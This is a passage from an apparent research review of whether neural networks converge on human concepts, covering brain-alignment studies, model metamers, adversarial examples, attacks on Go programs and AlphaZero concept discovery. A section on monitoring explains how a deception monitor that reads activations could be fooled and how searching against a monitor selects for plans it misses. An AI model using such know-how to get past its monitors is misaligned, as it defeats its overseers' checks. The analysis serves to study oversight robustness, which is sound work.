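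The controlled experiment is better evidence about the effect of scale, because the existing networks that Linsley and colleagues compared differ in many ways at once. But their comparison includes networks that outperform people, and the views differ most about those networks. Neither a levelling off nor a fall in the match supports the idea that vision models keep getting closer to the brain as they improve.

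Linsley and colleagues think that more accurate networks rely on different parts of the picture than people do. They had people highlight the regions that help to identify an object, then compared these with maps of the pixels that most affected each network's decision. As accuracy rose, the match peaked and then fell, because the better networks relied more on backgrounds, textures and watermarks. These maps are an imperfect guide to what a network uses. But if the explanation is right, training a network to use the same regions as people should also improve its match with the brain, and it does.

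More human-like behaviour did not come with a closer match to the brain, which is a reason for caution about inferring human concepts from human-like answers. But these are all image recognition networks, and a general-purpose system that has to do many other things might follow a different trend.

### Agreement on individual images

In *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, Saha, He and Khosla (2026), like Hosseini and colleagues, score each image separately. They rotate the representations of many models to bring them as close as possible to a common average, then recompute the average and repeat until the average stops changing. An image's score is the average similarity between its positions in the different models.

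Different groups of vision models gave high scores to the same images. Convolutional networks and transformers, for example, mostly agreed among themselves on clear, typical pictures of an object and disagreed on cluttered or unusual ones.

Saha and colleagues then applied the method to fMRI recordings of four people who had seen the same 1,000 photographs. The images on which the brains agreed were largely unrelated to those on which the models agreed. This was true even in high-level visual regions, whose function is closest to what the models learn to do.

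The result is suggestive but needs a larger study. If someone's attention wandered during a photograph, that photograph would get a low score regardless of what it showed. Scores from neighbouring brain regions agreed, but they came from the same people in the same scanning sessions, so a lapse of attention could have affected all of them. Splitting a larger number of people into two groups and comparing the groups' scores would test whether the scores reflect the photographs rather than lapses of attention.

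In a separate finding that doesn't depend on fMRI, how much the models agreed on a picture had no significant relation to how easily people could name, recognise or remember it.

### Language models and brains

Research on language models uses much the same method. People read or listen to a text in a scanner, and researchers use a model's representations of the text to predict the recorded brain activity. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 fMRI studies published since 2023, 22 of which use a fitted linear map.

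Several of these studies found that larger models predicted brain activity better. In one, by Antonello and colleagues, prediction improved in proportion to the logarithm of model size. But larger models usually have longer vectors, which give a linear map more features to predict from. Lin and colleagues controlled for this by measuring how much better each trained model predicted brain activity than an untrained one with the same design and vector length. With this control, the benefit of size shrank or even reversed.

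Other results in the review also make scale look less important. One study found that models trained on 100 million words, about as many as a child might hear, matched brain activity nearly as well as models trained on billions. Another found that models still matched activity in the brain's language regions after controlling for how well they predicted the next word, so prediction ability cannot fully explain the match. Training models to follow instructions improved the match by an average of 6 percent in one study, but made no significant difference in another that compared models of the same size.

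López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports the Platonic hypothesis. That seems too strong, given Lin and colleagues' result. The studies show that language models capture information also present in brain activity, but they don't show that models and brains become more alike as models grow.

### Human judgements of similarity

People can also report directly which things seem alike to them. In *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2026) asked 63 people to arrange 100 photographs on a screen so that similar ones were close together, and to do the same in separate sessions with captions of those photographs. Averaged across participants, the two arrangements had a correlation of 0.78. They were about equally good at predicting the fMRI responses of other people who had only looked at the photographs.

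This is the human counterpart of the agreement between vision and language models, but the correlation between one person's arrangement of photographs and another's arrangement of captions was only 0.16. The correlation is low partly because nobody places 100 items very precisely, and partly because people really do differ. A model that matches "human similarity" therefore matches an average that may not describe any one person.

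Simkova and colleagues also compared two networks with the same design, trained on the same photographs. One learned to predict the object categories in each photograph, and the other learned to predict a language model's representation of its caption. The second network predicted people's arrangements better. This suggests that language supplies some of the structure people use, although the choice of photographs may have given the second network an advantage. An algorithm had selected them to make the range of caption meanings as wide as possible, measured by a language model's representations.

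*Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction* compares over 200 networks with macaques, American children and adults, and the Tsimane, an indigenous people of Bolivia. The tasks were to match pictures by meaning, by the regularity of shapes or by the relations between items. As the tasks became more abstract, the choices of both networks and monkeys differed more from those of adults. The networks' internal similarity structure still partly matched that of every human group, so similar representations didn't guarantee similar choices.

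### Training models to be more human-like

If models don't become more human-like on their own, developers can train them to be. Linsley and colleagues (2023) added a second objective to ordinary object-recognition training, rewarding networks for relying on the same parts of a picture as people do. In all three sets of recordings, the six networks trained this way predicted monkey IT responses better than any other network tested. These six had standard architectures, so other accurate networks probably match IT poorly more because of their training than because of their architecture.

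Models can also be given additional training on people's judgements of similarity, as Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) did with vision models in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*. Mahner and colleagues examined nine models with this kind of training. In eight of them, the dimensions became more like those of other models, and the training also improved predictions of IT activity and of people's choices.

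These results are encouraging for oversight because they suggest that developers can make a model's representations more familiar without waiting for convergence. They are not evidence that models would converge on human concepts on their own, since people supplied the training target. Once developers train for similarity to people, a high similarity score becomes weaker evidence about everything the training didn't target. A model could learn to arrange everyday objects as people do while keeping unfamiliar distinctions for other inputs. An average score for 50 dimensions could rise whether the training had removed those distinctions or only made them too small to appear among the 50.

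## Does the agreement hold on unusual inputs?

Most comparisons of models with each other, with brains and with people use ordinary photographs and sentences. Two systems can agree on all of these and still follow different rules. Suppose a vending machine identifies coins by weight and a shopkeeper identifies them by the design stamped on them. They agree about every ordinary coin, so no test with ordinary coins would reveal the difference. But the machine would accept a blank metal disc of the right weight and reject a coin with tape stuck to it, while the shopkeeper would do the opposite.

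Researchers look for both kinds of disagreement in neural networks. The blank disc corresponds to a metamer, an input that a network treats the same as a physically different natural input. The taped coin corresponds to an adversarial example, an input with a small change that people hardly notice but that makes a network give a wrong answer.

People and networks can also disagree on images that nobody designed to make them disagree. *Comparison of human and marmoset basic-level face categorization based on shape* tested whether people and marmosets, which are small monkeys, could tell apart two faces defined only by shape. Both could, even when the size, angle, lighting and background changed. A standard image network scored 92.5 percent on a similar task with ordinary objects, comparable to people, but only 59 percent on the faces, where guessing would give 50.

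### Inputs that a network treats as the same

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, built metamers for image and speech networks as follows:

1. Run a natural image or sound $x$ through the network and record the activations $f_l(x)$ at one layer $l$.
2. Start a new input $x'$ as random noise.
3. Keep the network's weights fixed and repeatedly adjust $x'$ to reduce the relative distance between the two sets of activations, $\lVert f_l(x')-f_l(x)\rVert\,/\,\lVert f_l(x)\rVert$.
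4. Keep $x'$ only if its activations match those of $x$ far better than two random natural inputs match each other, and the network puts both in the same category.

In these networks, each layer depends only on the layers before it, so matching one layer also matches all later ones, though earlier layers can still differ.

In each experiment, about 20 people sorted the images into 16 categories or picked the word they heard in a sound clip from a list of 793. Metamers built to match the original's activations at an early layer looked or sounded much like the original, and people recognised them. Recognition fell for later layers and was close to chance at the last layers of all ten standard image networks. Many of the late-layer image metamers looked like noise, and the late-layer speech metamers sounded like noise. The networks still classified them as they had classified the originals.

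The test is fairly lenient, because people only had to name the category, not find the two inputs indistinguishable. Neither training on labels nor reliance on texture explains the results, because networks trained without labels and networks trained to rely less on texture gave similar ones.

Like people, other networks usually failed to recognise the late-layer metamers of a standard network. Across sets of metamers, their recognition rates correlated strongly with people's. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network ignores many differences between images that people and other networks respond to. Networks that agree about ordinary photographs can therefore disagree about whether an image shows a dog or nothing recognisable.

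If many of these blind spots are specific to one network, an image adjusted for several networks should be easier to recognise. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* by adjusting each image for several networks in turn. With groups of convolutional networks, the late-layer images remained recognisable. Other networks identified them about 42 percent of the time on average, compared with less than 20 percent in most earlier experiments. Groups of standard transformers gave no such benefit. The study used other networks and measures of image quality instead of human raters, so the evidence about people is indirect. Still, it fits Mahner and colleagues' finding that people can more easily interpret the dimensions that models share.

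The differences between networks are also systematic. In *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) fitted 80 image networks from 15 architecture families to recordings from two visual areas in each of eight people. They built 9,000 images, each designed so that one family would predict the same brain activity as for a target photograph. On a scale where 1 is the average difference between two unrelated photographs, the average error was 0.09 within that family and 0.41 in other families. The pattern of errors between families was almost the same for different sets of target photographs. Networks fitted to the same brain recordings can therefore differ consistently in which changes to an image they ignore.

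### Patterns that predict well but mean nothing to people

Tiny changes to a photograph can make an accurate network confidently wrong. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that these changes often exploit real patterns in the data that help networks classify ordinary images but that people don't see. Researchers had known about such errors for years, and many had treated them as a malfunction caused by too little data or by the geometry of high-dimensional spaces.

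They define a feature $f$ as any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two categories, labelled $y=1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0$$

It is robust if it still correlates with the label after an attacker has made the worst change $\delta$ from an allowed set $\Delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

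A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

For example, suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, each with independent random variation of standard deviation 1. In one category every pixel is brighter by 0.02 on average, and in the other it is darker by 0.02. Any single pixel is nearly useless for telling the categories apart, but the sum of all the pixels averages 200 in one category and −200 in the other, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right category 97.7 percent of the time. An attacker who shifts each pixel by just 0.04 toward the other category reverses the averages, and accuracy falls to 2.3 percent. The correlation between the sum and the label goes from 0.89 to −0.89.

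To show that real networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues changed ordinary training photographs slightly so that a standard network misclassified them, then relabelled each photograph with the wrong category the network had chosen. A photograph that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "frog". They trained a new network from scratch on these apparently mislabelled photographs and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

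In one version of the experiment, each photograph got a wrong label chosen at random. In the other, every photograph from a given category got the same wrong label, so all the dogs might be labeled as frogs. A network that learned from what people can see would then call real dogs frogs and score close to zero.

| Training data | Accuracy on small photographs | Accuracy on larger photographs |
|---|---|---|
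| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed photographs, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed photographs, same wrong label for the whole category | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The small photographs have ten categories, so guessing would give 10 percent accuracy. The last row is the most convincing, because the visible content of the training photographs pointed to the wrong answers. The new networks must have learned something from the tiny changes that also distinguishes real frogs from real dogs.

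This result also counts against treating agreement between models as evidence that they have learned human concepts. Adversarial examples built for one network often fool others, which Ilyas and colleagues attribute to the networks learning the same non-robust features. They compared five architectures, and the ones that learned more from the mislabelled photographs were also fooled more often by adversarial examples built for the original network. Models can evidently converge on predictive patterns that people can't see.

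Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a network relies on such features, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. That is too strong if it rules out people ever learning to detect these features with instruments. But the warning is fair for explanations in everyday terms such as "ears" and "fur", which could be accurate and still omit much of what determines the network's answer.

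Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment and got similar results, but found that some adversarial examples don't use patterns in the data. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting weights and checked whether an image that fooled the original also changed the copies' answers. If the copies' answers didn't change, they called the image an adversarial bug, meaning that it exploited a flaw specific to the original network. Weak attacks often relied on bugs, while stronger ones mostly changed non-robust features.

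Images designed to fool only one network are also fragile. When Crawford and colleagues applied small random crops, rotations and colour changes, about 86 percent of these images returned to the correct category, while about 95 percent of ordinary adversarial images kept their wrong one.

### A superhuman Go program with a blind spot

In Go, players take turns placing stones and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. In 2022, Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*). They trained a second program only on games against a fixed copy of KataGo, with less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The second program won over 97 percent of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength.

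The attacker was a poor Go player and lost to human amateurs. It beat KataGo by leading it to form a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring, which KataGo failed to protect. The attacker still won 72 percent of games even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Human experts could copy the strategy, and it worked against several other superhuman programs.

KataGo must have something that works like the concept of a safe group, or it couldn't beat professionals. In ordinary games, its judgement of which groups are safe seems to match or improve on human judgement, but it fails on groups that form a ring, which even beginners can learn to handle.

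Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. KataGo's developer had added positions with rings to its training. Tseng and colleagues trained another version over nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns improving. They also trained a new program with a transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network. The table shows the original result and how well a newly trained attacker did against each defence.

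| Defence | Search steps per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022 network) | 4,096 | 97% |
| Training on ring positions (May 2024 network) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these attackers used rings. The defences made attacks harder, and each defended network did well against the attacks it had trained on. But attackers could beat it again with small changes, such as a different arrangement of stones inside the ring, although people found the new positions no harder than the old ones. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the networks never learned a general concept of a ring. Kumar and colleagues' fracture hypothesis would explain this, since a network could be adding a separate rule for each variant, but these experiments tested how the programs played, not their internal mechanisms.

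The transformer result bears on convergence because it shows two separately trained programs sharing a misjudgement that people don't make. The transformer had learned only from its own games, yet it lost 2.5 percent of its games against the original attacker, which had trained against a different architecture and could barely play Go. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program meets only opponents that play as it does.

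### Where robustness stands

No general solution had appeared by 2026. The main defence for image networks is adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. In Crawford and colleagues' experiments, a network trained this way correctly classified 61.6 percent of small photographs when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 3 percent of the brightness range. It resisted adversarial bugs well, but changes of about 13 percent could still manipulate the features it relied on.

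Game-playing programs also remain vulnerable. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) found that programs trained by self-play on small card games were brittle when an opponent removed some of their legal moves, and that longer training didn't help. Language models have not become steadily more resistant to attack. According to *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), the share of successful attacks fell from 5.8 percent for Opus 4.8 to 2.7 percent for Fable 5, then rose to 8.2 percent for the next version.

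### People have illusions too

A defender of shared concepts can reply that human perception has blind spots too. People have three types of colour sensor, so physically different mixtures of light, called metamers, can look identical to them. And a system that ignored no differences could hardly recognise a dog from two angles as the same animal. The test is therefore whether the network ignores the same differences as people do.

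People might also have private blind spots, as individual networks do. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out, because their method of building metamers requires access to all of a system's activations, which nobody has for a brain. But they argue that changes to training and architecture greatly reduced networks' private blind spots, so a recognition system doesn't need to have so many.

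The best evidence that networks converge on human concepts comes from changes in training. Adversarial training made late-layer metamers easier for people to recognise in every image network that Feather and colleagues tried, while training on random noise of the same size didn't. Later attacks on robustly trained networks have also altered images in ways that people can see as a change of category. If the right training makes a network's mistakes look sensible to people, the disagreements between networks and people may be due to current methods rather than permanently alien concepts.

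In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) changed photographs in directions taken from a robustly trained network and used eight people's answers to find the smallest change each person could notice. People noticed changes based on the network's later layers more readily than changes based on its first layer, which suggests that its high-level features match human perception better. But the study measured texture-like summaries of images seen away from the centre of vision, so it doesn't show that the network and the participants shared concepts of objects.

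Robustly trained networks still differ clearly from people. Late-layer metamers were harder to recognise than natural images in every network, and among adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not reliably produce more recognisable metamers. Qian and colleagues cite evidence that robust networks still make different errors from people and may not use human-like features unless developers train them to. The reply therefore shows that networks can get closer to human perception, but none yet matches it.

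### What this means for monitoring

A monitor might check a model's activations for a concept such as "this plan is deceptive" and raise an alarm when the concept is present. Like the reporter in the vault example, the monitor could be right on every case that people can label and still be wrong on others. If it reads only one layer, it also can't distinguish two inputs that produce the same activations at that layer, even if the inputs look very different to a person.

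This matters more if something pushes the system towards cases where the rules differ. Noise images that one network classifies as dogs are harmless if nobody produces them. But training a model to avoid alarms, or letting it search for plans that pass the monitor, selects for behaviour the monitor wrongly accepts. Suppose a monitor misses one deceptive plan in 1,000. If a system tries 1,000 such plans and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 63 percent. With 5,000 plans, it is over 99 percent. The same kind of failure could occur with honesty even if the convergent abstraction hypothesis is true.

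Using several monitors helps against only some of these mistakes. If an input exploits a bug in just one monitor, others trained separately should catch it. But if the monitors were trained on the same data, they may all rely on the same non-robust feature and fail on the same inputs, much as different Go programs lost to the same strategy.

Patching has similar limits. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a fixed attack took little computing power compared with finding a new one, so a monitor could cope well with known tricks from an opponent that doesn't adapt. Against a system that learns, a defence should be judged by how much computing power it takes to train a new attacker that wins, as Tseng and colleagues do for Go, and not by its accuracy on past examples. Developers could test a monitor in the same way, by training a model to get past it and recording how much training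 that takes.

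## Can people learn concepts that only the machine had?

The disagreements between people and networks would matter less for oversight if people could learn the distinctions that networks make. The best-studied case is the chess program AlphaZero. It learned only by playing itself, so it could have developed any concepts that win games. Chess has centuries of recorded human games for comparison, and researchers can check whether a player has grasped an idea by asking the player for the next move.

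### The human concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people already had. They defined each concept as something a program can compute from a position, such as whether a player still has both bishops, how mobile the pieces are, or the overall score from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine. They trained linear probes for these concepts at every layer of the network and at many points in its training.

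Probes on the untrained AlphaZero network did badly. For many concepts they stayed poor until about step 32,000 of a million training steps, then improved quickly. The values the network implicitly gave pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens also approached those in chess books. This is some of the better evidence for convergence, because neither the training data nor the objective pushed AlphaZero towards human play.

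McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where a probe of AlphaZero's network was furthest off in estimating Stockfish's score. In 12 of them the estimate was too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. They explain that AlphaZero's search sometimes stops halfway through an exchange of pieces, so its network has to account for the next capture. Stockfish searches further in such positions, so its scoring function doesn't need to. The probe had found something close to Stockfish's score that also included a little planning, which supports Hewitt and colleagues' caution about giving human names to a network's concepts.

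For some concepts, the match got worse as AlphaZero got stronger. The accuracy of probes for Stockfish's measure of threats rose during training and then fell. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) report a decline across layers, rather than over training, in a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy, and its deeper layers with only 50 to 65 percent.

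Olah's conjecture predicts a rise and fall, but the decline across layers may have a more mundane explanation. The last layers of a chess network have to choose a move, and they may drop information that is no longer needed. McGrath and colleagues couldn't tell whether AlphaZero's later layers were choosing moves or computing concepts that nobody had probed for. They also used a method that groups activations into recurring patterns without using labels, and most of the patterns it found in later layers remain unexplained.

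Different training runs of AlphaZero also sometimes disagreed with each other. In one famous opening, Black has two replies that experts consider about equally good. Two of four runs ended up giving one reply about 90 percent of the probability, and the other two strongly preferred the alternative. These are preferences rather than concepts, but an auditor who learns one network's habits can't assume that the next network will share them.

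### Searching for a concept without a label

Probes can't find a concept that nobody has labelled. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) started from AlphaZero's decisions instead. Their paper, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, is the published version of the chess study described earlier.

AlphaZero combines a network, which suggests moves and estimates who will win, with a search that explores how the game might continue. The search leaves a record of the line of play it preferred and the lines it rejected. Schut and colleagues assumed that a plan has a reason behind it, and that this reason appears as a direction in the network's representations. Let $z_t^+$ be the activations at one layer after $t$ moves of the preferred line, and $z_t^-$ the activations after $t$ moves of a clearly worse one. They look for the vector $v$ that solves

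$$\min\lVert v\rVert_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^+\ge v\cdot z_t^-\ \text{ for all } t\le T$$

The condition requires the concept to be at least as present throughout the preferred line as in the rejected one. For plans that avoid something, the inequality reverses. Minimising $\lVert v\rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of $v$'s entries, favours vectors that use few neurons. The problem is convex, so an algorithm can find the best solution without getting stuck at a worse one.

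Suppose a layer has three neurons. Subtracting their activity in the rejected line from their activity in the preferred line gives 1, 0.5 and −1 after the first move, and 1, −0.5 and 2 after the second. A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequalities as written, so we require the two sides of each to differ by at least 1. The smallest vector that works is then (1, 0, 0), because the first neuron's activity is higher by 1 in the preferred line after both moves. Real layers have thousands of neurons, and each vector has to satisfy many more inequalities, since the method compares the preferred line with several rejected ones that branch off at different moves.

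Schut and colleagues looked for ideas that AlphaZero had learned late by taking positions from its games where two strong versions chose different moves. The versions were 75 rating points apart, a gap at which the better player scores about 61 percent of the points.

### Does AlphaZero know more than its human rivals?

Schut and colleagues chose the layers by comparing ranks. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and 17,184 from grandmasters' games through the same network. They then stacked each set of activations into a matrix and calculated its rank, the number of independent directions in which the activations vary.

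| Layer | Rank, human games | Rank, AlphaZero's games | Maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

At layer 19, the network's representations of AlphaZero's games span 412 more directions than those of human games, a difference of about 5 percent. The board positions don't explain this, because at the input AlphaZero's games span slightly fewer directions than human games. Schut and colleagues therefore searched for new concepts in layers 19 and 23.

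The comparison is a reasonable way to choose where to look, but it is weak evidence of how many concepts people lack. A direction counts towards the rank even if the activations vary only slightly along it, and it may not correspond to anything useful. Two sets of games could also have the same rank but span quite different directions. Both columns describe AlphaZero's representations, so if a grandmaster understands an idea but rarely reaches a position that calls for it, the idea would be missing from the human column.

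### What the filters removed

The search produced a large number of vectors, many of which represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues kept only the vectors that seemed new and that they could teach to another network.

For the teaching test, the researchers collected positions in which a given vector distinguished AlphaZero's preferred line from a worse one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that could already play chess but didn't seem to know the concept. They trained the student to match the teacher's move probabilities on some of the positions, then measured how often the two networks chose the same move on the rest. Students generally learned fast. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, they reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations of self-play.

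This stage removed 97.6 percent of the concepts, but students hadn't failed to learn that many. Schut and colleagues attribute the figure to their rule for choosing a student. The student had to be the latest version of AlphaZero that agreed with the teacher's top move in fewer than 20 percent of a concept's positions. So we can't conclude from the figure that 97.6 percent of AlphaZero's knowledge is unteachable, or that a person could learn only 2.4 percent of it.

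The novelty test asks whether a vector is easier to build from the directions found in AlphaZero's games or from those found in human games. With $k$ directions $u_i^h$ from human games and $k$ directions $u_i^a$ from AlphaZero's, the score is

$$\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^h\Big\rVert^2-\min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^a\Big\rVert^2$$

For example, suppose $v=(3,4)$, the main direction in human games is $(1,0)$, and the main direction in AlphaZero's is $(0,1)$. The human direction reproduces the 3 but not the 4, leaving an error of 16. AlphaZero's direction leaves an error of 9, so the score is $16-9=7$. A concept passed if its score was positive for every $k$ the researchers tried.

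The novelty test removed 27.1 percent of the concepts left after the teaching stage. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the teaching stage, and 17 or 18 of those would also pass the novelty test. The novelty test is fairly easy to pass because it sets no minimum margin. A concept would still count as new if human games explained it almost as well as AlphaZero's games did.

### Teaching four grandmasters

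Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, took part. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles from the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

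| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The 2023 preprint by Schut and colleagues put the fourth player's final score at 44 percent, which matches 7 out of 16. The published version also reports a gain of 6 percentage points for this player, although its counts imply 9. Either way, the fourth player solved just one more puzzle than before.

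One of the puzzles shows the kind of idea there was to learn. At move 9, the grandmaster playing White put a bishop on e3, a natural move that develops a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero put the bishop on g5 instead. Black attacks it by moving a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. Each side seems to have wasted a move, and the only difference from the grandmaster's position is that Black's pawn is on h6.

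The pawn matters five moves later. After some exchanges in the centre, a black bishop attacks White's queen. White leaves the queen where it is and captures a knight with a pawn. Black takes the queen, and White takes the bishop. By the usual piece values, White has given up 9 points for a knight and a bishop worth 6. White still has the better position, because the pawn on h6 has left Black's king exposed. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were on its original square.

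Each step is familiar to strong players, who often provoke a weakness and sometimes sacrifice a queen for an immediate attack. It was unusual to provoke this weakness to prepare a sacrifice whose benefits would emerge slowly. A second puzzle for the same concept involved a quiet queen move that prepared a pawn advance in front of White's own king. The grandmaster who saw these puzzles missed both ideas and called the pawn advance "not natural". He solved none of the concept's four puzzles at first, but later solved two of four new ones.

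### What the grandmasters may have learned

Overall, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12.

That standard error looks too small. The thirteen changes are whole numbers, with eight positive, three zero and two negative, and they must add up to 11. Even if they were as close together as possible, the usual formula would give a standard error of about 0.32. The improvement is still probably more than luck, but it is much less certain than the published error implies. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger one.

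The lack of a control group is a bigger problem than the small sample. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's surprising solutions, a player might improve just by considering stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players this experienced already look for such moves. Their experiment with student networks is a reason to take it seriously, because the examples evidently taught something general too. Networks taught with examples of one concept also improved on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and by more than networks taught with random positions. A better design would show some grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions for one concept and test them on another.

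The selection of concepts and players also limits what the study implies for oversight. The method looked only for concepts that a sparse linear direction could represent, and the researchers then discarded any that failed the teaching test. The four pupils were among the best chess players in the world. The study therefore supports the claim that some people can learn some concepts missing from human play. It doesn't establish what share of AlphaZero's concepts people can learn, and an auditor would worry most about the concepts these filters excluded.

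It is also unclear whether the players learned AlphaZero's concept or something else that led to the same moves. Schut and colleagues admit that they can't say exactly what the two puzzles above have in common. To characterise the concept, they fitted a graph of its relations to known ones, and found links to gaining space and recapturing material. Those links are plausible, but a player couldn't work out from them when to apply the idea. People therefore understand the concept only partly. The grandmasters had some success using it, but nobody has named it, and the researchers didn't ask the players to pick out new positions where it applied.

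### An unexpected way to add

In chess, people could partly learn to use a concept that nobody could state. With a much smaller network, everyone understands the task, but nobody knew how the network did it until researchers worked out its method.

The task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 50 plus 80 is 17, because 130 is one full turn plus 17. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30 percent of all possible sums. It memorised these quickly but kept failing on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the data, when it suddenly learned to solve nearly all of them.

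A person would add the numbers and subtract 113 if necessary. The network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. It does this at several speeds, or frequencies. At frequency $k$, a step of one moves $k$ places round the circle, so the number $a$ becomes the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k=2\pi k/113$. The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them using an identity from school trigonometry:

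$$\cos\theta\cos\varphi-\sin\theta\sin\varphi=\cos(\theta+\varphi)$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle for $a$ and $\varphi$ the angle for $b$, so the result is the cosine of the angle for $a+b$. A similar identity gives the sine. Each possible answer $c$ then gets a score that is roughly a weighted sum of $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ over the frequencies $w_k$, and every cosine equals 1 when $c$ is the right answer.

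In the main experiment the network relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single frequency can barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. At frequency 14, a step of 8 goes almost exactly once round the circle, so for the sum 50 + 80, the right answer, 17, scores 1 and the wrong answer 25, which is 8 higher, scores 0.998. With all five frequencies weighted equally, 17 scores 5 and 25 scores only about 1.4, because frequencies 35 and 52 give 25 negative scores.

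Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing the five frequencies from the network, which reduced its performance to chance. Removing the other frequencies improved performance slightly. When they replaced the network's output scores with the sum of cosines their account predicts, the error on unseen sums fell. These results are much stronger evidence than a successful probe, because they show that the network depends on the structure the account describes.

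Their analysis also showed that the trigonometric method was developing steadily while the network still did poorly on unseen sums. The sudden improvement came later, as training removed the remaining memorised answers. Someone watching only the test scores would have thought the network learned nothing general for thousands of passes.

Hardly anyone would think of adding this way, so the method is unfamiliar. But its components are all centuries-old mathematics, and a student who knows some trigonometry can learn the method in an hour. The queen sacrifice was also a new combination of known ideas. If most machine-only concepts are like this, people should be able to learn many of them. These examples are favourable, though, because chess players and mathematicians have had a long time to develop the vocabulary that the explanations use.

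### When the network looks stranger than it is

Multiplication on the same clock seemed harder. Earlier studies found that networks trained on it used all the frequencies at once, with no obvious structure. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) argues that researchers had been looking at the numbers in the wrong order.

On a clock with 7 hours, the powers of 3, starting from $3^0$, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then they repeat. Every number except zero is therefore a power of 3, and multiplying two of these numbers means adding their exponents. For example, 2 is $3^2$ and 4 is $3^4$, so their product is $3^6$, which is the same as $3^0$, or 1. This matches ordinary multiplication, since 2 times 4 is 8, which is one full turn plus 1. A network that has learned each number's exponent can multiply by adding, and it can add with angles as before.

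Nguyen rearranged the numbers from 1 to 112 by their powers of 3 and repeated the analysis. Four frequencies now stood out. In the new order, 496 of the 512 neurons in the network's middle layer had most of their activity at a single frequency (the threshold was 85 percent), compared with none in the ordinary order. Unlike Nanda and colleagues, Nguyen didn't report removing the frequencies, so the causal evidence is weaker. The mechanism also appeared in only about 80 percent of training runs.

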